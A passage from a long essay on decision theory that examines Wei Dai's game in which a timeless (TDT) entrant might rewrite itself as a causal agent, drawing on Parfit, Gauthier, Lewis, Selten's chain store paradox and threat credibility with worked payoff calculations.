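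The scope reply also gives the entrant no reason to stay timeless. Yudkowsky didn't think an agent's theory was flawed just because the alphabetical game gave the agent a reason to rewrite itself. By the same standard, a TDT entrant that finds itself in the middle row should become causal and take the 6. The scope reply defends TDT against the charge of inconsistency by conceding that on some problems an agent would gain by changing.

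People also disagree about which problems are fair, since oddly constructed tests can make any theory look bad. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) argue against CDT using a single choice in which a CDT agent voluntarily loses money on average. They distinguish this from set-ups that reward agents simply for using a given theory. Winning in such a set-up is not much evidence that a theory is right.

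*Problematic Problems for TDT*, a LessWrong post from 2012, starts with an obviously rigged version of Newcomb's problem, in which Omega leaves box B empty if it detects that the agent runs TDT. It then describes a subtler version that is harder to dismiss. Before you choose, Omega simulates a TDT agent facing the same problem and puts $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent takes only that box.

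A TDT agent in the room can prove that its choice matches the simulated agent's, so it takes only box B and gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. Omega filled the boxes without considering who would choose, so they hold the same money for everyone. CDT's defenders have long complained that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. The post asks whether there is any intelligible sense in which this problem is unfair and Newcomb's is fair, and whether agents are more likely to meet problems like Newcomb's than problems like this one. In Dai's game, the causal agent also profits from a choice that TDT agents make for their own reasons.

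### Small groups that defect safely

Before Dai's comment, Yudkowsky had thought about how someone might defect alone in a prisoner's dilemma and predictably get away with it. He decided this might be possible if the defector acted for unusual reasons, because other players' choices would then be uncorrelated with the defector's. But he thought the conditions were much harder to meet than Dai's example suggested, because a reason is no longer unusual if everybody acts on it.

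To see how this works with Dai's payoffs, let s be the share of your possible opponents who will decide as you do, and suppose that all the others cooperate whatever happens. If you cooperate, everyone does and you get 5. If you defect, your expected payoff is

1 × s + 6 × (1 − s) = 6 − 5s

Defecting is better when s is below one-fifth. A small group of like-minded agents can therefore gain by defecting against a large population, but a large group that defected would mostly hurt itself.

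If your group is large, you might try to leave it. You could roll dice, say, and defect with some small probability x, so that your move no longer matches everyone else's. Unfortunately the other members have the same motive and can think of the same trick. If they all defect independently with probability x, the expected payoff for each of them is

5(1 − x)² + 6x(1 − x) + x² = 5 − 4x

so the plan costs every member 0.4 if each defects one time in ten. Yudkowsky concluded that you can't get into a small group by deciding to, because the decision is itself correlated with the decisions of others in the large one. He suggested that a lack of correlation might be a nonrenewable resource, which agents can preserve but can't create.

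This is a strong argument against a general policy of turning causal. If many members of a population convert and then play each other, each of them gets 6 − 5s, where s is now the share that converted. When s is above one-fifth, they would have done better if nobody had converted. But the argument has less force in the game that Dai described. Omega's agents can't rewrite themselves, so the entrant is the only player that can act on this reasoning. Even if many entrants in separate games think alike, they never play each other, so they could all convert and get 6 each if Omega's agents went on cooperating.

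The argument also doesn't apply to agents who are already in a small group. A few native causal agents among many timeless ones didn't have to decide to become causal, and they do better if nobody can tell who they are. Dai still lists this version of his problem among the open questions in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* and asks what it implies.

### What Yudkowsky conceded

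Yudkowsky granted something close to this in his reply to Dai. He considered extending TDT to cases where certain agents "magically" get to go logically first, and where these agents form a small group that looks just like a large one but isn't correlated with it. He would then "perhaps" agree that the small group might decide to defect no matter what, knowing that the large group would cooperate anyway. He thought this depended entirely on the assumption that the small group could go first, and he called his theory's incompleteness about logical ordering "the real key issue".

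Dai agreed that this was a big part of the puzzle, but he guessed that solving it wouldn't fully explain why agents with less understanding should do better. He also thought that TDT agents who move simultaneously would still have a bargaining problem.

He was also puzzled that Yudkowsky and Nesov talked so confidently about correlations between agents. He wrote that we don't know how to assign a probability even to a simple unproven mathematical statement, so he didn't see how anyone could calculate the correlation between two agents that aren't identical or provably equivalent. Yudkowsky answered that people reason intuitively about such correlations all the time, apparently to good effect, but admitted that he had no good formal theory of it. By his own account, he had only picked out a handful of easy logical inferences and added those to the usual causal graphs. This gap matters for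 the substitution argument. A timeless entrant that keeps its code and plays D gets 6 if its choice is independent of its opponents' choices and 1 if they move together, and TDT as it stood in 2009 had no general way to work out which was true.

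## The view that adopting a theory and being right to follow it are separate questions

Dai and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a timeless entrant gains anything by becoming causal, but both thought that such a gain could count against TDT. Some philosophers would say that it couldn't, because which theory the entrant should run is a separate question from which theory is right about how to choose. On their view, the entrant might do well to turn itself into a causal agent even if CDT is mistaken.

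*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a 2010 LessWrong post, distinguishes evaluating an agent's dispositions, meaning its settled tendencies to act in certain ways, from evaluating its acts. It draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who had argued for the distinction since the 1980s.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, describes a robber who will start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. Ignoring the threat would be irrational, but giving in is also dangerous, because the robber may kill the whole family to lower his chance of getting caught. So the man takes a drug that briefly makes him very irrational. The robber sees that threats no longer work on him and that he is in no state to call the police. While the drug lasts, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve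 them. Parfit thinks that taking the drug was rational but that what the man does under its influence is irrational.

Omega's agents read the entrant's code much as the robber observes the effects of the drug. If Parfit is right, the entrant can have an excellent reason to become causal even if there is no reason to think causal reasoning is correct. The comparison isn't perfect, because the rewritten entrant does nothing crazy in the game itself. If CDT is a mistake, it will hurt the entrant elsewhere, for example in Newcomb's problem.

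### Predictors who reward irrationality

Causal decision theorists rely on the same separation to explain why they leave Newcomb's problem with only $1,000. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, attributed this to a Predictor who rewards irrationality. David Lewis agreed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, named after a taunt that one-boxers aim at two-boxers. He replied that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because it wasn't there when they chose. He preferred to say that the Predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the irrational choice doesn't cause the money to be there.

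Lewis then asked whether one-boxers have to accept this moral too, and he decided, with regret, that they don't. Suppose the Predictor changes sides. He now fills box B just when he expects the player to make whichever choice is irrational according to evidential decision theory (EDT). There are three possibilities:

- If taking only B is the irrational choice, he fills B for people who take only B. Taking only B is then very good news, so EDT recommends it.
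- If taking both boxes is the irrational choice, he fills B for people who take both, and EDT recommends taking both.
- If neither choice is irrational, he never fills B. Taking both boxes is then better by $1,000, so taking only B is irrational after all.

Each possibility contradicts itself, so nobody could set up this game. An EDT agent can therefore consistently believe that rational choices never leave people predictably poorer. Lewis called the dispute a standoff.

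But his proof only covers a Predictor who rewards choices. A Predictor could instead fill box B for anyone who runs CDT and leave it empty for everyone else. A CDT agent would then take both boxes and get $1,001,000, while an EDT agent would get at most $1,000 whatever it did. If the EDT agent had known in time, it would gladly have adopted CDT without thinking that CDT was true. So even one-boxers should accept Gibbard and Harper's moral when the reward depends on an agent's theory. Dai's game is like this if Omega's agents defect against timeless defectors and cooperate with causal ones.

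### Gauthier's defence of dispositions

David Gauthier thought the two questions belong together. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he adapts an example from Hume about two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both will do better if they harvest together. The neighbour will help first if he expects help in return. But the first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, and he doesn't care about his neighbour or his reputation. Once his own crops are in, helping will be work with no benefit to him. Both men know this, so each harvests alone.

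The farmer would gain by sincerely assuring his neighbour that he will return the help. He is a poor liar, so an insincere assurance wouldn't work. But he can't sincerely promise to do something that he believes he will have sufficient reason not to do. Gauthier concludes that the farmer is mistaken about his reasons. In Gauthier's view, he should judge whole courses of action, and the best one he can choose is to give the assurance and keep it. Giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it would benefit him even more, but he can't choose that combination, because being sincere involves intending to keep his word.

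One could object that harvesting alone is the best a rational person can do in this situation. Gauthier replies that rationality, unlike weak arms, doesn't limit which acts are possible for someone, because it is a way of selecting among them. He finds it troubling if a person who selects well can expect to do worse by their own aims. Yudkowsky made the same complaint in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, writing that "rational agents do not go around helplessly wishing they were less rational". He regarded the need to bind oneself in advance as a burdensome second-best. But Gauthier admits that even his own account can't guarantee that acting on one's reasons will make one's life go best, because people deliberate at different times and their situation changes in between.

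Parfit's best-known objection is about threats. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he had described *threat-fulfillers*, who always carry out their threats, and *threat-ignorers*, who never give in to any. If everyone can see everyone else's dispositions, it's an advantage to be a threat-ignorer, because threat-fulfillers won't make threats that they would have to carry out to their own detriment.

In one example, a threat-fulfiller and a threat-ignorer are on a desert island with a bomb. The threat-fulfiller wanted a slave, and the other person became a threat-ignorer to stay free. In a momentary lapse, the threat-fulfiller threatens to blow them both up unless the other hands over a coconut. The threat-ignorer knows that refusing will get them both killed.

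Gauthier first held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that the agent acquired in the reasonable belief that it would make their life go better. He once accepted the implication that it is rational to die over a coconut. He later required that the agent must still have reason to think that acquiring the disposition made their life go better. But Parfit imagines a case in which the disposition saved the threat-ignorer's life some time ago and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The disposition has still done more good than harm, so the revised principle also implies that the threat-ignorer should refuse and die.

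Gauthier could say instead that the disposition must benefit the agent *now*. This gives a sensible answer about the coconut, but it undermines his position on promises. Being trustworthy helps the farmer while he is making the agreement, but once his crops are in it only harms him, so the new principle would let him break his word.

The same difficulty arises if an entrant becomes causal for Dai's game and later faces Newcomb's problem. Gauthier's first principle implies that taking both boxes would be rational because the entrant once had good reason to become causal, which is hard to believe. The last principle implies that acting causally would be rational during Dai's game but irrational in Newcomb's problem. This is more plausible, but it doesn't make CDT the correct theory, because it allows an agent to follow CDT only while doing so is advantageous.

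Gauthier also argued more directly from the standard view, on which an act is rational if it is expected to be best for the agent. He pointed out that people who held his own view would do better than people who held the standard one. By the standard view, it is therefore rational to believe Gauthier's, and he concluded that his view was true. Parfit reports the philosopher Shelly Kagan's objection that if the standard view is true, Gauthier's must be false, since the two conflict, and if the standard view is false, it doesn't matter which beliefs are rational according to it.

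Kagan's objection applies equally to both sides in the dispute over Dai's game. If TDT recommends becoming causal, that is no evidence for CDT. If TDT is true, CDT is false, and if TDT is false, its recommendation is not evidence for anything. By the same reasoning, a CDT agent's choice to rewrite itself to take only box B is no evidence that taking only box B is rational.

But Dai also claimed that his game proves TDT isn't reflectively consistent, and Kagan's objection doesn't affect this claim. A theory that recommends its own replacement may be flawed even if the replacement is no better. Parfit would disagree, since he thinks the standard view can recommend acquiring a disposition and still be right that acting on it is irrational.

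A commenter on the LessWrong post gave what is probably the best reply to Parfit, which is that rational action should mean whatever arranges for the best expected results. Under any other definition, somebody can always describe a situation in which an agent does worse by being rational. An agent can still lose by being "taxed for being a given program", but such a loss depends on something the agent doesn't control, so it doesn't reflect how well the agent decides. This definition makes rationality worth having. It also lets supporters of TDT dismiss losses that depend on an agent's program, although an entrant that can rewrite itself has some control over its program.

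### The argument from riches, reversed

If winning the million in Newcomb's problem shows that people who take only box B reason better, the same argument should apply to Dai's game. The causal entrant finishes that game one point ahead, so it should count as the more rational one.

A TDT supporter could answer that Omega's agents merely happen to reward causal code. But Gibbard and Harper say the same about the Predictor in Newcomb's problem, so anyone who accepts this answer in Dai's game can no longer treat the million as proof that one-boxing is rational. To argue from the payoff in Newcomb's problem but not in Dai's game, TDT supporters need a standard of fairness that separates the two cases.

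CDT's defenders can't use Dai's game as positive evidence for CDT, because if a million dollars proves nothing about rationality, neither does one extra point. They can still use the game to show that their opponents' favourite argument leads to a conclusion their opponents don't want.

Dai asks whether it is better to be reflectively consistent or to win. An agent that only wants paperclips should clearly choose winning. Someone who separates the question of whether to adopt a theory from the question of whether it is right to follow it can agree, and add that winning doesn't settle whether TDT is true.

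People who separate these questions must then explain how to decide which theory is right to follow. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz appeals to judgements about cases and to general arguments, such as theorems that derive the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler constraints on preferences. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later put forward in place of TDT, recommends refusing to pay a blackmailer $1 even when the secret would ruin you. Schwarz finds this insane, but he concedes that Yudkowsky and Soares find paying irrational and that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. Giving up the argument from riches therefore means losing what at least looked like a neutral test.

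Schwarz also shows that the test was never entirely neutral, because its result depends on how you measure success. Among people already facing the blackmailer, those who pay do better, but among people in general, those known to refuse may do better because they face fewer blackmailers. The second comparison matters to an engineer building an agent to do well over its lifetime. You are in the engineer's position in Dai's first version, where you submit a program, so you should send whichever program gets 6, whether or not you believe the theory it runs.

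An engineer could also keep the theory and change what the agent wants. In one of Schwarz's examples, a woman and her clone each get 5 years in prison if both confess and 1 year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets 10 years. If each cares about the other's sentence as much as her own, she will want to minimise the total. If the other stays silent, confessing raises the total from 2 years to 10, and if the other confesses, the total is 10 whatever she does. So a CDT agent with these preferences has no reason to confess. Schwarz would build agents like this for a world like ours, where Newcomb's problem practically never comes up.

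### No theory earns the most everywhere

No decision theory can make its users the richest in every problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that for any theory X and rival theory Y, someone could set up a problem that pays agents simply for using Y. An agent using X would then do worse, however good X was. They think it is a more serious problem for a theory if its users lose money voluntarily.

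In their example against CDT, a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The seller has already put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. She never predicts that the buyer will take both, so at least one box contains money. The buyer must therefore think that at least one of them has a 50% chance or better of holding the $3. A CDT buyer values that box at ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50 or more, and buys it. But whichever box it takes is full only 25% of the time, so on average it loses

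$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25

If the seller offers the day before to cancel the sale for $0.20, a CDT agent that can't bind itself will pay, because it expects to lose more if the sale goes ahead. It could have kept all its money by refusing both offers.

The timeless agents in Dai's game don't fare quite this badly. Omega's agents accept an average of 2.5 because defecting would get them 1, and they can't leave the game. An entrant that stays timeless gets 5 when it might have got 6. The difference looks like a voluntary loss only if the entrant could have converted safely.

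A theory can also come out poorer when nobody is rewarding its rival. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, gives an example in which Chooser sees the result of a fair coin toss and then plays Up or Down. A Demon sees the move but not the coin, and wants to guess how the coin landed. The Demon has also predicted, almost perfectly, what Chooser would do after each result. Chooser's payoffs are:

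| Coin | Chooser plays | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

Everyone should play Up after heads. After tails, an EDT agent reasons that if it plays Up, the Demon will have expected it to play Up every time. The move then gives the Demon no information, so the Demon guesses at random and Chooser gets 34 on average. If it plays Down, the Demon will have expected that too and will correctly guess tails, for a payoff of 44. So it plays Down, getting 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

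Weatherson compares this with a version of causal decision theory that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow defends. After tails, it adds up what each move would yield under each possible prediction. Up yields 34 if the Demon predicted Up and 40 if it predicted Down, while Down yields 22 and 44. Up has the higher total, so this agent plays Up every time, and the Demon can only guess at random. Its average is

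(40 + 400 + 40 + 28) ÷ 4 = 127

The causal agent is much richer, but partly by luck. Lowering the 400 to anything below 60 would make the EDT agent the richer one, although neither agent considers that number when deciding what to do after tails. Weatherson argues that the argument from riches shows which theory you would have been best off adopting at the start, and that a theory about which act is best now isn't meant to answer that question.

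The example doesn't count against updateless theories, because an agent that picks a whole plan before the toss would compare 127 with 42 and play Up every time. Weatherson explicitly leaves open whether defenders of such theories can use the argument from riches.

Schwarz describes a case against FDT in particular. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends having children, while a CDT agent in his place would remain childless and be happier. That CDT agent is in much the same position as Dai's causal entrant, since he owes his existence to his father's timeless reasoning but does well by reasoning causally himself.

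### What a causal agent would turn itself into

CDT agents would often want to rewrite themselves too, but they wouldn't become ordinary TDT agents. Yudkowsky claimed that a CDT agent able to modify itself would become "a crippled and inelegant form of TDT". Such an agent judges a rewrite by what it will cause, so it would design its successor to take account of other people's predictions only where the rewrite can still influence them.

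Suppose a CDT agent rewrites itself at 8 in the morning and will play Newcomb's problem twice that afternoon, once with a Predictor who copied its code at 7 and once with a Predictor who will copy it at 9. The rewrite can make the second Predictor fill box B, so the successor will take only that box from him and get $1,000,000. The first Predictor already has his copy, which the rewrite can't affect, so the successor will take both of his boxes and get $1,000. A TDT agent would take only box B each time and get $2,000,000 in all.

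The successor also ignores any similarity between its choices and those of distant agents that the rewrite can't affect. If an exact copy of the original CDT agent left on a spaceship the day before the rewrite and then independently rewrote itself in the same way, the two successors would still defect against each other in a prisoner's dilemma.

A causal theorist can accept all this and say that the successor was only a useful device. But it is odd for the successor to treat two equally accurate Predictors so differently because of when it rewrote itself. This gives supporters of TDT an objection to CDT that doesn't depend on which agent ends up richer.

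A CDT entrant would not want to change itself for Dai's game alone. But if it also expects to face Newcomb's problem later, and can rewrite itself before anyone examines it, it would choose a program that takes only box B from the Predictor and still defects against Omega's agents. A TDT entrant with the same opportunity would also choose that program, if Omega's agents would cooperate with it.

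## Whether each side's threat is credible

A timeless entrant gains by rewriting itself only if Omega's agents would punish a timeless defector and leave a causal one alone. In the comments under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Dai argued for this by considering the threats each side could make. Omega's agents would rather the entrant stayed timeless, so they can adopt the policy "play D if you self-modify". The entrant can resolve to self-modify anyway, and punishing it would then only make them lose their cooperation with each other. Dai thought the side with the credible threat would win, meaning a threat that its maker would have reason, or be bound, to carry out if it failed to deter.

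His payoffs give the following tree. The entrant's payoff comes first, then the average payoff for each of Omega's agents.

```
Entrant
 ├── stays timeless ........................... 5, 5
 └── becomes causal; Omega's agents read the code
      ├── they cooperate (tolerate it) ........ 6, 2.5
      └── they defect (punish it) ............. 1, 1
```

The entrant has less to gain and more to lose than Omega's agents. It gets 5 if it gives way, so it gains 1 by prevailing and loses 4 if both sides carry out their threats. Omega's agents get 2.5 each if they give way, so they gain 2.5 by prevailing and lose 1.5 in a clash. If the entrant thinks they will tolerate its conversion with probability t, converting is worth 6t + (1 − t), which is more than 5 only when t is above four-fifths. The stakes alone suggest that the entrant would back down, but Dai expected Omega's agents to back down because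 by the time they read the code, it is too late to prevent the conversion.

The two sides in Dai's game disagree about whether the entrant should convert, but both want to avoid 1, 1. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) argues that in such mixtures of conflict and common interest, a bargainer can gain by visibly losing the ability to back down. An entrant that overwrites its own decision procedure does this thoroughly. But Omega's agents can't modify themselves, so they can't back down from whatever policy they already have. The question is which policy a timeless agent would have.

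### The chain store

Economists know this tree from a game about price wars. Selten (1978), in *The chain store paradox*, imagined a monopolist with branches in 20 towns and one potential competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter the market. If one enters, the monopolist can respond with cooperative prices or with aggressive ones that hurt them both. The payoffs in each town line up with Dai's:

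| Dai's game | Entrant | Omega's agents | Selten's game | Competitor | Chain store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays timeless | 5 | 5 | Stays out | 1 | 5 |
| Converts, tolerated | 6 | 2.5 | Enters, cooperative prices | 2 | 2 |
| Converts, punished | 1 | 1 | Enters, aggressive prices | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs rank in the same order, though the numbers differ. A competitor does best by entering without a fight and worst in a price war. The store does best if the competitor stays out, but if the competitor enters, the store would rather share the market than fight.

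In the twentieth town, the store has no later competitor to deter, so if somebody enters, it takes the 2 and doesn't fight. The competitor there foresees this and enters. Fighting in the nineteenth town therefore can't keep anyone out of the twentieth, so the store doesn't fight there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. The store gets 2 in every town, or 40 altogether. Yet if it fought the first eleven entrants and this scared off the other nine, it would get 9 × 5 = 45. In the working paper that preceded the article, *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974), Selten called this a "disturbing disagreement" between plausible behaviour and game-theoretic reasoning. He thought a theory of limited rationality was needed to explain what people really do.

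Omega's agents are in the same position as the store in the twentieth town. They play a single game, so punishing one entrant can't deter others. Their only possible reason to punish is that this entrant can foresee the punishment.

### Two equilibria

Dai had already noticed that the version with a submitted program has at least two equilibria, and the tree has the same two. In one, Omega's agents would punish a causal program, and the entrant stays timeless because converting would lower its payoff from 5 to 1. The agents never have to punish anyone, so they would gain nothing by dropping the policy.

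In the other equilibrium, Omega's agents tolerate causal programs and the entrant turns itself into one. The entrant's payoff would fall from 6 to 5 if it stayed timeless, and the agents' payoff would fall from 2.5 to 1 if they punished causal programs.

Selten's method rules out equilibria like the one with the threat. According to Econlib, he introduced it in 1965 to reduce the number of possible solutions to a game. A *subgame* is whatever is left of the game from some point onwards. An equilibrium is *subgame perfect* if the players' plans are also in equilibrium in every subgame, including those that nobody expects to reach. Once the entrant has converted, Omega's agents choose between 2.5 and 1. A plan to take the 1 isn't an equilibrium of that subgame, so only the equilibrium in which the entrant converts is subgame perfect.

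Strictly speaking, this test needs a small change, because Omega's agents can't tell whether the program they face belongs to a convert or to an agent that was always causal. The economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson devised *sequential equilibrium* for cases like this. It requires every player to choose well at each point given its beliefs about how the game got there. Trockel, in an analysis of the chain store, argues that perfect equilibria don't capture any aspect of rationality beyond this one. The change doesn't help Omega's agents, because they get 2.5 by cooperating with a causal program and 1 by defecting, whatever they believe about the entrant's past.

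### Agents that choose policies

Game theorists usually assume that players see each other's actions and nothing else. Under that assumption, you learn very little when somebody taps a baseball bat and tells you what happened to the last person who cheated him. If such threats worked on you, he would benefit from making them even if he had no intention of hitting anyone. Whether his threat is credible therefore depends on what he would want to do once you had cheated him, which is the test used in subgame perfection.

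But the entrant in Dai's game knows how Omega's agents work. If their code contains a policy of punishing causal programs, the entrant can know this without taking anyone's word for it. The policy might then be worth having even though the agents would regret carrying it out.

Dai gave a simpler example in another discussion. A, who can predict B accurately, decides whether to cheat B, and then B decides whether to punish A at some cost to itself. An updateless B will punish, because A would probably not cheat a B that punishes. But A can reason the same way. It can decide to cheat no matter what it predicts, and expect B to foresee this and realise that punishment is pointless. Dai concluded that subgame perfection no longer seems reasonable for updateless agents, and that it's unclear what could replace it. Without it, nothing rules out either equilibrium or the threat that supports it.

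Omega's agents, though, run TDT, which isn't updateless, and Yudkowsky granted in the same discussion that TDT has difficulty with punishment. B believed that A wouldn't cheat someone who punishes cheats. When A cheats anyway, B learns that this belief was wrong, and if it updates, it may no longer have a motive to punish. Yudkowsky thought TDT did better in Parfit's Hitchhiker, where an agent that has reached town can still reason that it would not have got the ride if it weren't going to pay.

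On this account, Omega's agents would tolerate a causal program. They read its code before they choose, and they update on it. If they believe their threat works on every timeless entrant, they must conclude that the program belongs to a native, whom no threat could have influenced. If they believe the threat doesn't work, punishing is also pointless. TDT as Yudkowsky sketched it in 2009 therefore seems to give Dai what he needs, even if natives are rare.

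That wouldn't prove much, because Yudkowsky had said that his theory was unfinished in exactly this area. The more interesting question is whether Dai's argument works against opponents who can stick to a policy of punishing, as updateless agents could.

### How many natives it takes

Dai found the entrant's vow more credible than the agents' threat because he stipulated that everybody knows Omega mostly picks CDT agents, and Omega's agents can't punish converts without punishing natives too. He wasn't sure how to formalise credibility among TDT agents, but he thought the idea made intuitive sense.

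The argument is stronger than it first looks. If the threat succeeds completely, no timeless entrant converts, so every causal program that Omega's agents read belongs to a native. All of the punishment then falls on players the threat couldn't have deterred.

Dai didn't say how many natives it would take to make the policy too expensive, but one can work it out from his payoffs. Let p be the share of entrants who are natives. Assume that natives can't change, that every timeless entrant gives way to the threat, and that every timeless entrant converts if there is no threat. If Omega's agents punish causal programs, they get 1 when the entrant is a native and 5 when it isn't:

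p × 1 + (1 − p) × 5 = 5 − 4p

If they tolerate causal programs, every entrant arrives causal and they get 2.5. Punishing is therefore the better policy when

5 − 4p > 2.5, that is, when p < 5/8

Each native lowers their payoff by 1.5, from 2.5 to 1, while each timeless entrant that stays timeless raises it by 2.5, from 2.5 to 5. They lose nothing overall if there are at most five natives for every three such entrants.

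| Share of natives | Agents punish causal programs | Agents tolerate them |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 62.5% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.4 | 2.5 |

Even if 60% of entrants are natives, so that Omega has mostly picked CDT agents, its own agents still do slightly better by punishing them all.

This isn't a quirk of the payoffs Dai happened to choose. Write R for what each player gets from mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector. Punishing pays when p is below

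(R − S) ÷ 2(R − P)

In any prisoner's dilemma P is greater than S, so this is always more than one-half. The threat is therefore still worth making when a bare majority are natives, provided that it deters everybody else. The formula doesn't include the payoff of 6 for exploiting a cooperator. Raising that payoff would tempt the entrant more, but it wouldn't change how many natives there could be before the threat stopped being worth making.

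Dai's case is much easier to make under a stricter notion of credibility, in which we hold the entrants' behaviour fixed and ask only whether Omega's agents would rather drop the policy. When there are no natives, they are indifferent, because they never have to punish anyone. When there are natives, they get 5 − 4p by punishing and 5 − 2.5p by tolerating, so they would drop the policy however small p is. This eliminates the equilibrium with the threat without requiring subgame perfection.

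But if one entrant in a hundred is a native, the agents' loss is only 0.015 per game, and by dropping the policy they would lose the 2.5 they gain from each of the other ninety-nine. Holding the entrants' behaviour fixed only makes sense if they wouldn't notice the change of policy, and they would, since they know how Omega's agents work. The threshold of 5/8 therefore seems the better measure of when opponents who can stick to a policy would want this one.

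### Whom the threat can move

The threshold assumes that the threat deters every timeless entrant, but the entrant's vow is supposed to prevent that. If the entrants all convert anyway, Omega's agents get 1 by punishing and 2.5 by tolerating, so they should tolerate even if there are no natives.

There are also cases in between. If the threat deters a fraction d of timeless entrants, punishing yields

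1 + 4d(1 − p)

This is above 2.5 when d(1 − p) is above 3/8, which means more than three entrants in eight must be timeless players who stay timeless because of the threat. Even with no natives, the policy would fail if it deterred fewer than three timeless entrants in eight.

The policy is also worth less if some timeless entrants would have stayed timeless regardless. Suppose half of them accept Yudkowsky's argument that a TDT agent should never want to become causal. Omega's agents then lose less by tolerating causal programs, because these entrants cooperate without any threat, but they still lose as much as before by punishing each native. The threshold drops from 5/8 to 5/11. If every timeless entrant agreed with Yudkowsky, the agents would have nobody to deter and so no reason to punish causal programs.

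Natives may not protect anyone if they can rewrite themselves too. Dai allowed CDT agents to do this when he pointed out that they would change themselves before facing Newcomb's problem. Suppose Omega's agents are known to punish causal programs. A native then gets 1 if it stays causal and 5 if it turns itself into a timeless agent, or into any other program that Omega's agents can see will cooperate. Its new code will physically cause them to cooperate, so CDT itself recommends the change.

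A native CDT agent like this treats the agents' policy as a fact about the world, since their code already exists, and does whatever is best given that fact. It makes no vow of its own. So a CDT agent that can plan and rewrite itself is very easy to deter. Cousin_it's Bob, who runs CDT because of a mutation and can't rewrite himself, is not easy to deter.

Therefore, p should be the share of entrants who will be causal whatever Omega's agents do. Suppose 90% of entrants are native CDT agents, but two-thirds of these know the policy and can rewrite themselves. Then only 30% of entrants will be causal regardless, and punishing yields 5 − 4 × 0.3 = 3.8. The threat is well worth making, even though Omega has picked CDT agents nine times out of ten, as Dai asked.

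A timeless entrant that vows to convert is trying to join this immovable group. A single entrant would hardly change the group's size, but timeless entrants who reason alike will all vow or all give way. If they all vow, the immovable share rises from p to 1 and punishing becomes pointless; otherwise the share stays at p.

Dai's argument therefore works fully when immovable natives make up more than 5/8 of entrants. Omega's agents would then tolerate causal programs even if every timeless entrant would have given in, so a timeless entrant can convert and take the 6 without making a vow. Below 5/8, punishing is worthwhile if timeless entrants would yield to it, and vowing is worthwhile if Omega's agents would yield to that. Which side should yield depends on whose policy the other has to take as given, not on the base rate.

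Even above 5/8, the numbers have to be common knowledge, as Dai stipulated. An entrant that thinks natives are plentiful will convert, but Omega's agents may punish it if they think natives are rare. It then gets 1 instead of 5.

### Hiding among players who can't be moved

Kreps and Wilson had used a similar idea in 1982 to explain why a chain store might fight after all. In their model, competitors aren't quite sure what kind of monopolist they face, and a few monopolists prefer a price war to sharing the market. An ordinary monopolist can fight the early entrants to look like one of these, and competitors stay out as long as they think it might be one. This can work even if the unusual monopolists are rare, because the store benefits from its reputation in many towns.

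In their model, the player who makes the threat can be mistaken for one who would gladly carry it out, whereas in Dai's game the player who defies the threat can be mistaken for one who can't respond to it. Omega's agents would like to do what the monopolist does. If the entrant thought there was more than a one-in-five chance that Omega had built them to punish causal programs no matter what, it would stay timeless, and they would get 5 without punishing anybody. But they can't bluff because the entrant knows how they work, while the entrant can bluff them because they know its code but not its history.

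Nesov doubted that this kind of hiding was as safe as Dai supposed, because looking like X doesn't protect you from the inference that "X probably resulted from such a plot". If becoming causal is a good disguise, other timeless agents will think of it too, and opponents will start to suspect that a causal program is a disguise. That suspicion may also hurt agents that were causal all along. Nesov concluded that timeless agents would have to decide among themselves what to look like, because configurations that let you move first are "a limited resource".

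Omega's agents have a reason to defect only if there are enough converts to make a policy of punishing causal programs worthwhile. Suspecting that an opponent is a convert does not give them a reason by itself.

Dai's payoffs also put a size on Nesov's limited resource. Suppose again that natives can't change, and let m be the share of entrants who are timeless players that convert when Omega's agents tolerate it. The other timeless entrants stay as they are. The agents get

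5 − 2.5(p + m) by tolerating causal programs, and 5 − 4p by punishing them

if the threat would deter all the converts. Punishing becomes the better policy when 2.5m is greater than 1.5p, which means when m is more than three-fifths of p. Every five natives can hide three converts. If 30% of entrants are natives, another 18% can safely convert. Once more than that do so, Omega's agents would do better to punish every causal program, and natives would fall from 6 to 1 along with everyone else who looks like them.

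In this example 70% of entrants begin timeless, so only about a quarter of them can use the disguise, and each would like to be among them. If they all reason the same way, they can't agree that some should convert and the rest shouldn't unless something distinguishes them or each chooses at random. This illustrates why Nesov thought his remark was a step towards working out how timeless agents bargain.

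Dai accepted that it seemed to be such a step, but his argument was aimed at people who aren't TDT agents yet. Nesov's reply still matters to them, though a little less directly. A native causal agent has nothing to hide, but it can still suffer if too many others imitate it, because it does well only while Omega's agents lose less by tolerating causal programs than by punishing them.

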